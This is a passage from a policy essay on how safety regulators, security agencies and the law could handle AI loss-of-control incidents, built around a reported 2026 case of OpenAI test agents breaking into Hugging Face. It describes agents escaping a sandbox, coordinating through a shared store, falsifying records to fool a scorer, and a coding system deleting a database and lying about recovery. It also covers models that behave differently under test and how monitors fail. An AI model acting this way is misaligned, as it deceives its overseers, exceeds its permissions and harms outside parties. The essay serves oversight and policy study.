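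*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives a reading closer to the text. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought the test exclusion probably did not apply, and that deception was possible but hard to establish. METR later found falsified records, which strengthened the case for deception, although the agents mostly aimed these at the automatic scorer. The hardest condition to meet is that the event showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents identically, so their laws have the same gap.

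Arnold and Llerena object that these laws require a report only once a company knows that a model was deceptive or dangerous, even though reports are meant to help people find that out. Even a compulsory report has to include little more than the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies. Arnold and Llerena would also ask how secure the sandbox was, what incentives the agents had, and whether anything similar had happened before.

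A lower threshold could produce more reports than an office can read, and companies might look less carefully for problems they would have to disclose. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise less urgent cases in periodic reports. This seems a reasonable compromise for cases like the notes in May, provided someone reads the reports soon enough to act on them.

OpenAI now also supports a lower threshold. It has asked California to strengthen SB 53, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Newsom ordered officials to propose ways to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the reporting rules, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after* (2026).

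### Investigations that reach the organisation

Leveson warns against fixing only the immediate cause of an accident. A control system usually weakens over time, as people grow complacent or their understanding of the process goes out of date, and then some event exposes several weaknesses at once. An investigator should therefore ask why the organisation let its controls weaken.

The report from the outside investigation at OpenAI gives good evidence of what the agents did, but much less of why the company carried on testing. According to Mission Local, the researchers from METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. Their access covered 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. A public investigator with the right to demand records would not have needed OpenAI's consent to examine its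 safeguards and response.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened his own investigation. A prosecutor can obtain documents a company would prefer to keep private, but employees who fear legal consequences may be less frank about their mistakes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, is also conducting an inquiry into AI developers. Its powers could help if a company had misled the public about its safeguards, but they are less suited to deciding how a laboratory should contain its agents.

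### Orders to shut a system down

Safety regulators can usually close a dangerous site. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a similar power over large AI systems. The sponsor's draft dates from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, although many people saw the bill as a response to it. The bill was introduced on 23 July, according to Congress's records.

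The bill would require large developers to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. They would have to report a serious incident within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary could order them to act, and they would have to preserve the model and its activity data, which would help investigators. A company could appeal an order but would have to comply in the meantime. Ignoring the order could cost it up to $20 million a day. A supporter quoted by Rep. Lieu's office argues that no law currently guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems.

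The bill defines loss of control much more broadly than SB 53 does. It covers a model that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, even if no one is harmed. If the housing association's agent ran on a large enough model, its false repair records might count. But the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a structured test. A lawyer could argue that they left the test when they entered another company's servers, but the draft does not settle the point.

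Lawmakers have a good reason to protect tests, because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and would do so less if every success led to a shutdown order. A narrower exclusion could protect whatever stays inside the test environment while leaving anything that reaches outsiders subject to the rules.

The government may also be too slow. Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to consult two other senior officials and decide that an incident had occurred. The agents at Hugging Face spread from one server to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. The developer would probably have to stop the first attack, though a government order might prevent a second.

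### What this approach would miss

Safety regulators rely heavily on tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers found much higher emissions when they measured the cars on the road, and European regulators later added road tests. AI regulators could likewise look at records of real use and rely more on barriers that would work even if a model behaved badly. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote to cheat, a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

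A second weakness is the assumption that the thing being regulated will not respond to the rules. Unlike a boiler awaiting inspection, the agent in the imagined intelligence agency changed its behaviour according to which decisions staff would check. Defenders of the safety approach can reply that regulators have always dealt with people, who respond to rules too. Barrett and colleagues note that engineers already use STPA for organisations whose staff may deceive their managers, though an AI system may be able to deceive faster and on a larger scale.

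STPA also doesn't need failure probabilities, so it avoids the mistake of multiplying the failure rates of barriers that an agent can get past one at a time. Leveson and William Young have extended the method to security as STPA-Sec, in which analysts consider how someone could deliberately cause an unsafe control action. For the repairs agent, they would ask how it could keep the manager from pressing the pause button, as well as why she might forget to press it.

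STPA can produce a long list of ways to lose control, but because it doesn't assign probabilities, a regulator can't use it to determine which are most likely or whether the remaining risk is low enough to grant permission. As Barrett and colleagues acknowledge, no method of hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list. A regulator would still need people who try to break the system, and a way to judge how hard they had to work.

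Failure data can also go out of date. An inspector can learn from thirty years of burst boilers because new boilers resemble old ones, but a developer may replace an AI model within months, and the new model may have new abilities. Regulators can best deal with this by recording the causes of failures as well as their rates. A count of incidents from 2025 might be a poor guide to a model from late 2026, but the finding that training rewards agents for cheating remains useful as long as developers train models that way. SB 53 helps a little by requiring a new public report for each new or substantially modified model.

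Rules take a long time to write. In September 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required audits and a kill switch. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security by focusing only on the largest models. SB 53 became law a year later and took effect in January 2026, and by November California was already considering how to strengthen it. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have moved state policy forward by about two years. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the break-in, though nobody can test this.

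Lawmakers can reduce the delay by letting a regulator update the details, as Arnold and Llerena recommend. The Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary update some of its main definitions within 90 days and then every year. Safety cases also help, because the developer has to explain why its latest system is safe even if no rule covers that system yet. But the regulator then needs staff who understand the system well enough to reject a bad explanation.

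Regulators can do least about risks they cannot observe. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so reports under the law may include little about military AI. Regulators can learn somewhat more about companies' internal models, because large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from using them every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation, and they may be the first to see a problem.

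Regulators would find AI activity abroad even harder to oversee. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU's AI Act lets European authorities exchange confidential information with other countries, so an American regulator might learn of an incident first reported in Europe. This depends on governments being willing to cooperate. Wiener told Mission Local that anyone can already download and alter countless AI models, many of them developed overseas. A regulator cannot inspect a foreign laboratory that refuses access, and people running a downloaded model in secret are unlikely to submit a safety case.

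## What security agencies would do and what they would miss

Security agencies are used to dealing with people who refuse inspection. An intelligence service worried about a foreign army works out what the army could do and what its leaders want, rather than asking it for a safety case. The service watches for signs that they are about to act and helps keep them away from likely targets. If an attack comes anyway, it tries to identify who was behind it, contain them and discourage the next attempt.

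The first step, assessing capability and intent, only partly works for an AI agent. Its capability is easier to judge than an army's because its developer can test it repeatedly, but its intent is much harder to judge. Analysts usually infer what a government wants from its history, its interests and what its officials tell each other in private. A new AI model has no history, and its written reasoning is incomplete evidence of its intent. An agency would therefore rely more on the second step, watching for warning signs.

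### Indications and warning

During the Cold War, US intelligence analysts developed a method called indications and warning to anticipate missile launches, troop deployments and military build-ups. They listed in advance what an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving fuel and field hospitals to a border. Each item on the list is called an indicator, and an observation of it actually happening is called an indication. As indications accumulate, analysts raise the level of warning, and officials carry out the response they planned for that level.

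Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, applied the method to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They drew on four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts. The US military defines an indicator by what it reveals about an adversary's intention or capability. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues instead count any behaviour that could be a step towards loss of control, so an analyst can use their list without deciding what a system intends. Their seven indicators include:

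- Unauthorised resource acquisition, in which a system seeks access, permissions or outside help beyond its limits.
- Deception, in which it creates false beliefs in people by misstating or leaving out important information.
- Goal misgeneralisation, in which it learned the wrong goal in training, where the error did not show, and pursues that goal competently in a new situation. For example, a system that distributes humanitarian aid might deliver quickly by neglecting people who are hard to reach.

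The five indicators of loss of control are scheming, manipulation, self-preservation, gradual drift in behaviour and goal misgeneralisation. A spy might scheme or manipulate people. Goal misgeneralisation requires no intent to mislead, and a safety engineer would include it in a hazard analysis.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven have appeared in experiments, academic research or real use. One of their cases is the coding system that wiped a company's production database, then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. They conclude that the system had discovered that it could avoid correction by deceiving people. The reason for the false claim is uncertain, because a system that was wrong about restoring data would have made the same claim. The fake records are harder to explain as a mistake.

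The think tank's warning levels depend on where such behaviour appears and how serious it is:

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
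| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm on a large scale |

The break-in at Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale. It began in a test, which suggests level 1. But the agents used stolen logins, coordinated with each other, falsified records and harmed an outside company, which suggests level 4. An agency would have to decide before the next such event whether a test that reaches another organization's servers still counts as a test.

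The method also depends on having time to react. An army may need weeks to prepare an invasion, whereas the agents at Hugging Face spread within hours. OpenAI did have about two months of warning, from the first notes in its shared store to the attack, but nobody had agreed what to do if such signs appeared.

False alarms make such an agreement harder. Suppose the laboratory that reportedly had six incidents in 141,006 evaluations had used a monitor that caught all six but also flagged 1% of the other evaluations. The monitor would have raised about 1,410 false alarms, or 235 for each real incident. After investigating the first two hundred alerts and finding nothing, staff might well let the next flagged run continue. Cold War analysts had similar trouble with military exercises, which can look like preparations for war. Waiting for several indications at once reduces false alarms but delays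 the warning.

Somani and colleagues at RAND identified this gap in July 2025, a year before the break-in. They found no clear threshold at which a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers write procedures for raising the alarm and rehearse them regularly. They also recommended that governments consider compulsory reporting, track computing resources, and give developers' employees a protected way to disclose problems.

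They wanted containment measures that work quickly and can change with the situation. Ordinary defences such as firewalls and malware detection might be too weak, and containment might fail altogether if a system had already gained control of significant resources. They also recommended safety cases and a stronger safety culture, which a safety regulator would ask for too. Their emergency plan therefore needs both security agencies and safety regulators.

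### The agent as an insider

Restricting access is simplest when the opponent is outside the system. An AI agent usually starts with a login and assigned tasks, so security staff would treat it as a possible insider threat.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) updated its guide to insider threats in 2026. According to a summary by ExecutiveGov (2026), a news site about the US government, a good programme involves identifying what most needs protection, assessing the risk from individual insiders, and intervening when somebody seems to be moving towards harm. It also involves controlling and tracking access to limit both deliberate and accidental damage.

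Controlling and tracking access suits AI agents well. The housing association could give its repairs agent its own login, let it close a request only after the tenant confirms the repair, and keep a log that the agent cannot edit. These measures would help whether the agent was cheating to meet its target or had misread an email, so nobody would first have to determine what it intended.

Other parts of the model depend on the insider being a person. A bank can check a cashier for debts, grudges and criminal convictions before hiring him. Once hired, he knows he could lose his job, pension and freedom if he steals. An agent has no career to lose and no loyalties for an investigator to check. If a cashier starts behaving oddly, his manager can talk to him and perhaps arrange help. The nearest equivalent for an agent is retraining, which the housing association cannot do to a model it rents.

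Many organisations require two people to approve a large payment. If each wrongly approves one bad payment in 100, and their mistakes are independent, both will approve only one bad payment in 10,000. If two copies of the same AI model do the approving instead, they may make the same mistakes. If they always do, one bad payment in 100 will go through, the same as with a single approval.

Removing one copy may not help much either. Dismissing a dishonest cashier usually removes the danger to a bank, but OpenAI's agents left material in the shared store that helped later agents. An organisation that ends an agent's run therefore has to search for what the agent left behind.

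Some of the differences between an AI agent and a human insider favour the defender. A developer can read at least some of an agent's reasoning, repeat the same test many times, and freeze a copy for study, none of which an employer can do with a cashier. The insider-threat model is useful for deciding what an agent may access, but much less useful for predicting what it will do.

### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

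Six security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint advice on AI agents on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), is for organisations that build, sell or use agents. It appeared a week before an agent at OpenAI first tried to reach the internet through the shared store.

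The agencies recognize that some dangers do not come from an attacker. Their section on agents that behave unexpectedly includes specification gaming. For example, an agent told to maximize a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart. The agencies also warn that an agent may behave differently during an evaluation, try to avoid being shut down by misrepresenting what it has done, or hide a weakness it has discovered. They acknowledge that rules for managing people do not always work for AI agents.

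Their central advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend:

- giving every agent a separate identity and only the permissions it needs;
- requiring human approval for high-stakes actions;
- separating agents from each other and from the logs of their work;
- automatically reducing an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly;
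- keeping earlier versions, so that operators can return to one that behaved well.

Several of these measures address weaknesses that the break-in later exposed, such as the shared store and the falsified records. However, the agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. This safeguard could fail in the same way as two approvals from copies of one model, unless the organisation uses different models and checks that they do not share faults.

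The agencies still tend to use terms that imply a human attacker. They use "rogue agents" for agents that somebody has compromised, and they mention insider threat where a malicious actor exploits an agent's legitimate access. Even their section on unexpected behaviour opens with a malicious employee who persuades an agent to delete firewall logs. An organisation that learned the terms from this guidance might not apply either to an agent that broke its rules on its own.

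### A rehearsal for an attack without a sponsor

RAND tested how officials might respond to such an agent on a national scale. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, beginning in spring 2025, of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Participants in each two-hour session played the senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president.

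The exercise began with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were happening worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems around the world and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

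The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If the cause was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The president could not mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation.

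They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted the government could shut down particular systems quickly, especially since private companies own most of them. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread so widely.

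In the second part, all four groups wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. They disagreed about whether to encourage the public to destroy dangerous machines, because people might wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

Smith and colleagues deliberately made the attacker impossible to identify in the first part, so participants unsurprisingly wanted better ways to identify attackers. A more useful result is that choosing one response ruled out the others. A wrong first guess, which wastes time in most investigations, could have started a war with a country whose help the United States needed.

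### Looking for someone to catch and deter

Security investigators usually look for a person or government behind an attack. That approach misled Hugging Face at first in July 2026, and it would have misled them too. They could have spent weeks looking for a motive and a foreign server, even though the AI agents' developer was a company in California.

A security agency could reply that there is often someone to find. A criminal may have hijacked the agent through prompt injection, or a government may have sent it. Investigators can also consider several explanations at once, and participants in RAND's exercise asked for a way to tell accidents from intentional attacks. An easy improvement would be to ask AI developers early whether they are running tests that could explain an intrusion. This might not have produced a quick answer in July, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents had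 attacked Hugging Face. The question would have helped only if it prompted the company to check.

Deterrence has a similar problem because it often works by threatening punishment, which means little to an agent with no career, freedom or possessions. RAND's participants requested deterrence against governments that might take advantage of the crisis, but for the agent itself they wanted a means of counterattack.

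Deterrence can also work by persuading an opponent that an attack will fail. This is more promising for AI agents, since they may consider the chance of success. The check that OpenAI's agents wrongly believed in deterred many of them from submitting a correct answer they already had. But it also led them to attack another company, which was much worse. A defender who makes one approach unattractive has to consider what the agent will try next, and should preferably leave it an honest way to report that a task is impossible.

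People can still respond to punishment. The prospect of prosecution or a lawsuit may make a developer test its agents more carefully, even though it has no effect on the agents themselves.

### Developers, secrecy and training

Security agencies tend to see companies as victims to protect or partners to consult. RAND's participants noted that most people who understand AI models well work in private companies, so the government would probably need AI laboratories' help in a crisis. In July, however, OpenAI was both the source of the attack and a crucial witness, and it held much of the evidence. An agency that depended on the company's help might hesitate to ask it awkward questions.

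Security services already investigate their own staff when they look for spies. An agency could also ask outside evaluators to check what a developer reports. These evaluators would need to examine the company's safeguards, which the outside investigation at OpenAI left out. Somani and colleagues likewise found that independent evaluators did only limited checking of developers' tests.

Secrecy can prevent other companies from learning from an incident. If a security agency had learned in May about the notes in OpenAI's store and classified the information, other developers would not have known to look for similar activity, even though some of their agents were reportedly improvising message boards too. Aviation investigators avoid this problem by publishing what they find.

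Agencies can reply that they publish warnings, such as the Five Eyes guidance, and can share a pattern without naming the company. They also have a reason for secrecy that crash investigators usually lack, since details of a break-in could help criminals or other AI agents repeat it. A reasonable compromise is to publish why the safeguards failed but restrict details of how the agents got through.

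The most serious omission may be the failure to examine how the AI was trained. A security team's work is largely finished when it has expelled the intruder, repaired the damage and closed the routes the intruder used. If an AI agent broke in because training had rewarded cheating, the developer's next model may do the same, perhaps more skilfully. Returning to an earlier version, as the Five Eyes agencies recommend, stops the immediate problem but does not show what was wrong with the training.

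The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners partly answer this criticism. They advise developers to use adversarial tests to look for specification gaming and to reward security as well as performance. They also recommend system-theoretic approaches to security, which include STPA. Security agencies know how to make a network harder to attack, but this guidance is only advice, and developers still decide what to reward in training.

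### When a foreign accident looks like an attack

An agent that escapes from a test in one country may break into a system in another. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Australia and the United States are allies, so retaliation was unlikely. If the portal had belonged to the Chinese government, its officials might reasonably have suspected the US government.

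The United States and China took several years to agree on a way to talk about such incidents. In 2024, American officials travelled to Switzerland to discuss AI risks. Chinese officials treated the Americans' concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese side naturally regarded American proposals for limits as a trap. The two governments nevertheless agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

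After Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue about risks and benefits. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, but the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Neither government explained what would count as an incident, how the channel would work or who would run it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*.

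Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would fit Triolo's description if it crossed the border, but probably not Chan's.

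His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel is most useful for accidents, because both sides want the truth known quickly. But an attacker can use the same channel to claim that its agents escaped. The other government would need evidence, such as test records or access to the model, before believing any claim of an accident. It might not get any, because the records could reveal how advanced the model was.

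One precedent is the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of certain accidents with nuclear weapons. But governments track their own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies run most tests of advanced AI. Triolo points out that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. California's law did not require a report of the break-in at Hugging Face. Even with a working channel, the US government could not have warned anyone until OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

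Expectations for the dialogue have remained modest. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent later said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That principle would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which involved no military.

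The channel is still worth having, because a call about a minor escape would give both governments some practice before they had to decide whether a serious one was an act of war. Participants in all four RAND sessions wanted to cooperate with China against a rogue agent, and suggested building a back channel beforehand so that both sides would already be familiar with the danger. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make a similar case in the title of *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

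### The move towards security bodies

Governments have been giving security bodies a larger role in AI oversight. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on dangers such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. A US task force followed in October 2026, and US agencies published practices for handling "control incidents" the same month.

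One practical argument for this change is that cybersecurity agencies already respond to break-ins at short notice, and intelligence services can learn about foreign laboratories that no regulator may enter. The Five Eyes agencies argue that organisations should handle AI within their existing cybersecurity arrangements, because AI systems run on ordinary computers and networks and face many of the same threats. A hospital attacked by an AI agent would then call the people it already calls about other intrusions, without first having to work out who sent the agent.

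Security concerns also get politicians' attention. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Trump administration showed little interest in continuing Biden's talks with China. Its attitude changed in spring 2026 after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that many people in government and industry regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Years of warnings about misaligned goals had not had this effect.

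Critics often call such a change securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that unusual powers and secrecy seem justified. The change may draw attention away from other harms. An agency that looks for spies and hackers is unlikely to take an interest in a lending model that discriminates against minorities, though the model may do more everyday damage than an escaped AI agent.

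A body whose job includes staying ahead of China also has a reason to let a risky test continue. The Straits Times reports that Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Security agencies that break into foreign networks may want to keep quiet about a software flaw that an AI agent has found, so that they can use it.

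The British institute's work since the change suggests the name matters less than critics fear, at least for loss of control. It has counted unsanctioned actions by agents with live internet access and reported on the agent that altered its earlier activity after somebody challenged it. Neither study required a human attacker. But the institute tests models largely with their developers' cooperation and cannot order a company to change how it trains them.

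## Who is to blame when no person intended the harm

Calling an AI agent's break-in an accident can seem to excuse the company that built the agent. The AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objected to the word for that reason in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. (X-risk means existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.) He expected companies to release AI systems recklessly and leave other people to suffer the consequences unless regulation prevented it. If disaster followed, he thought, calling it an accident would absolve people who "should have known better". He thought "misuse" was wrong too, because it suggests a villain, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view, most people are just selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

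Several readers replied that people routinely blame each other for accidents. John Wentworth wrote that the word "accident" made him think of an obvious risk that nobody had dealt with, as in most industrial accidents. Rohin Shah, lead author of the Google DeepMind paper that treats misaligned AI as an adversary, noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes imagined a driver who shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and accidentally drives into an IKEA. He also pointed out that President Carter's commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station assigned plenty of blame.

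Another reader, Olivier Coutu, noted that road safety specialists are giving up the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody was at fault. Since usage varies, Byrnes proposed a way to check whether the dispute was about more than the word. Krueger could replace "accident" with a phrase meaning an incident that the people who started the AI did not specifically intend or want, and see whether he still objected. Krueger still objected because he thought the phrase assumed a single AI program, which left out many other ways for things to go wrong. He had also already written that "a known side-effect is not an accident".

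Whether a side effect was known is a question of fact. The break-in at Hugging Face was an accident if the word means only an unplanned and unwanted loss, but calling it one does not establish what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand or why the company carried on testing. A harsher word would not establish these things either. Rob Bensinger warned in the same discussion that if people spoke of "recklessness risk", researchers who did not feel reckless would assume they were not to blame.

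### Competition as a cause

Krueger mainly objected to sorting every risk into either accident or misuse. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) had already criticised this division because it draws attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended also looking at structural causes, meaning the incentives and competition that decision-makers face. Similarly, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

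One example is a fatal crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

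Shah worried that "structural" sounds as if nobody in particular did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but he had the opposite worry about "accident", which might lead people to think that developers only needed to be more careful. The Uber case supports both worries, because competition helps to explain why the engineers switched off the brake, but they still chose to do it. Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse were a poor pair of categories. If two countries fought a war with AI systems and everyone died in the crossfire, he would not necessarily call it either one.

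It is unclear how much competition contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face. The outside investigators did not examine how OpenAI responded to warnings, so their findings cannot show whether the company resumed testing quickly to keep up with rivals. If it did, a promise by OpenAI to be more careful might not last. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that countries often deal with such pressure through regulation and legal liability that apply to every competitor, so that careful companies do not lose out to careless ones.

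### Hacking law and a person's intent

US prosecutors charge hackers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 40-year-old law against entering computers without authorization. Orin Kerr noted in the *NYU Law Review* that most such laws require the defendant to know both that he is gaining access and that he lacks permission. In criminal law, as Just Security explains, a person acts knowingly if he is aware of the facts that make his conduct a crime, even if he doesn't know it is illegal. Ignorance of the law would therefore not excuse OpenAI, but the company could point out that it did not know its agents were on Hugging Face's servers until a week after the attack ended.

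Mukherjee and Chang (2026) say blame is hard to assign because AI systems act with great independence but are not legal persons, while criminal law is based on a person's guilty mind and guilty act. A company can commit a crime, but prosecutors generally have to show that particular employees had wrongful intent, according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*. In the Hugging Face case, the clearest written evidence that anyone knew the access was unauthorised comes from the agents, which are not employees. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, saw no sign that the companies had told their agents to enter other networks. In AP's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), he said it would be hard to attribute an agent's intent to the company.

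Some commentators think OpenAI's own announcement describes a crime. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* lists the elements as access to a computer, lack of authorisation, a deliberate act and a bad result, and notes that the law requires neither malice nor a profit motive. Most of these are easy to establish, but the deliberate act is harder because the agents acted deliberately and OpenAI apparently did not.

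In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled on part of this problem in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon's website for users. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. It reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" gains access, meaning a person or a company, and that the agent is only a tool. The judges stressed that their decision was narrow and did not cover claims for compensation under other laws. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* doubts that the ruling should reassure OpenAI or Anthropic, which were running their own agents.

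Identifying the user doesn't settle the question of intent. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that a man in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. Even if the man counts as the one who accessed the system, he didn't mean to break in.

### What carries over from United States v. Morris

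The closest precedent is probably *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit considered a program that did more damage than its creator intended. In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was. He designed the worm to spread widely without slowing computers down, but he miscalculated how often it would reinfect machines.

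Copies piled up, and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Morris and a friend sent anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. A jury convicted Morris, and the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

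The law then covered anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby causes at least $1,000 of loss. Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the loss as well as the access. The judges disagreed, mainly because Congress had changed the wording. The 1984 version put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, but the 1986 version put "intentionally" only before the access.

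Morris did not direct the worm to each computer it entered, so his case shows that a person can be guilty of break-ins that a program carries out by itself. A developer who deliberately sent an AI agent into another company's network could not avoid conviction under the 1986 wording by showing that the agent did more damage than expected.

But Morris wanted his worm to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI had told its agents to attack only the test targets and tried to keep them off the internet. The Second Circuit's reasoning in upholding Morris's conviction therefore helps OpenAI. The court explained that Congress had chosen the word "intentionally" to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, and failing to secure a sandbox looks like carelessness. Prosecutors would have a better case if OpenAI's staff had been practically certain that the agents would break into someone's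 system and had let them continue, because criminal law often treats such knowledge much like intent.

Congress has since rewritten this part of the law, and one clause now covers a person who intentionally gains unauthorised access and "recklessly causes damage". Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, think a prosecutor could use this clause against a company that switches off a capable model's safeguards and runs it connected to outside networks. That may be reckless, but recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. The act also lets victims sue, but only over violations of the act itself.

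British law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause harm online. Such an offence would not require anyone to have intended the break-in, because the wrongful act would be the release.

### Recklessness, negligence and strict liability

A victim can often claim compensation without proving intent. Suppose a tiger escapes from a private zoo and injures a neighbour. The owner was reckless if he knew the lock was broken and left the tiger behind it anyway. He was negligent if he never checked the lock, since a reasonable owner would have done so. Under strict liability, the traditional rule for keepers of wild animals, he has to pay even if the lock was sound and he had checked it that morning.

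Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, drew a similar comparison when he told AP that a tiger's owner is responsible for not putting a lock on the cage, though he hesitated to call AI models tigers without locks. In his version, the owner is at fault for leaving off the lock, which is negligence or recklessness. The traditional rule is harsher because it holds the owner liable even if the cage had a good lock.

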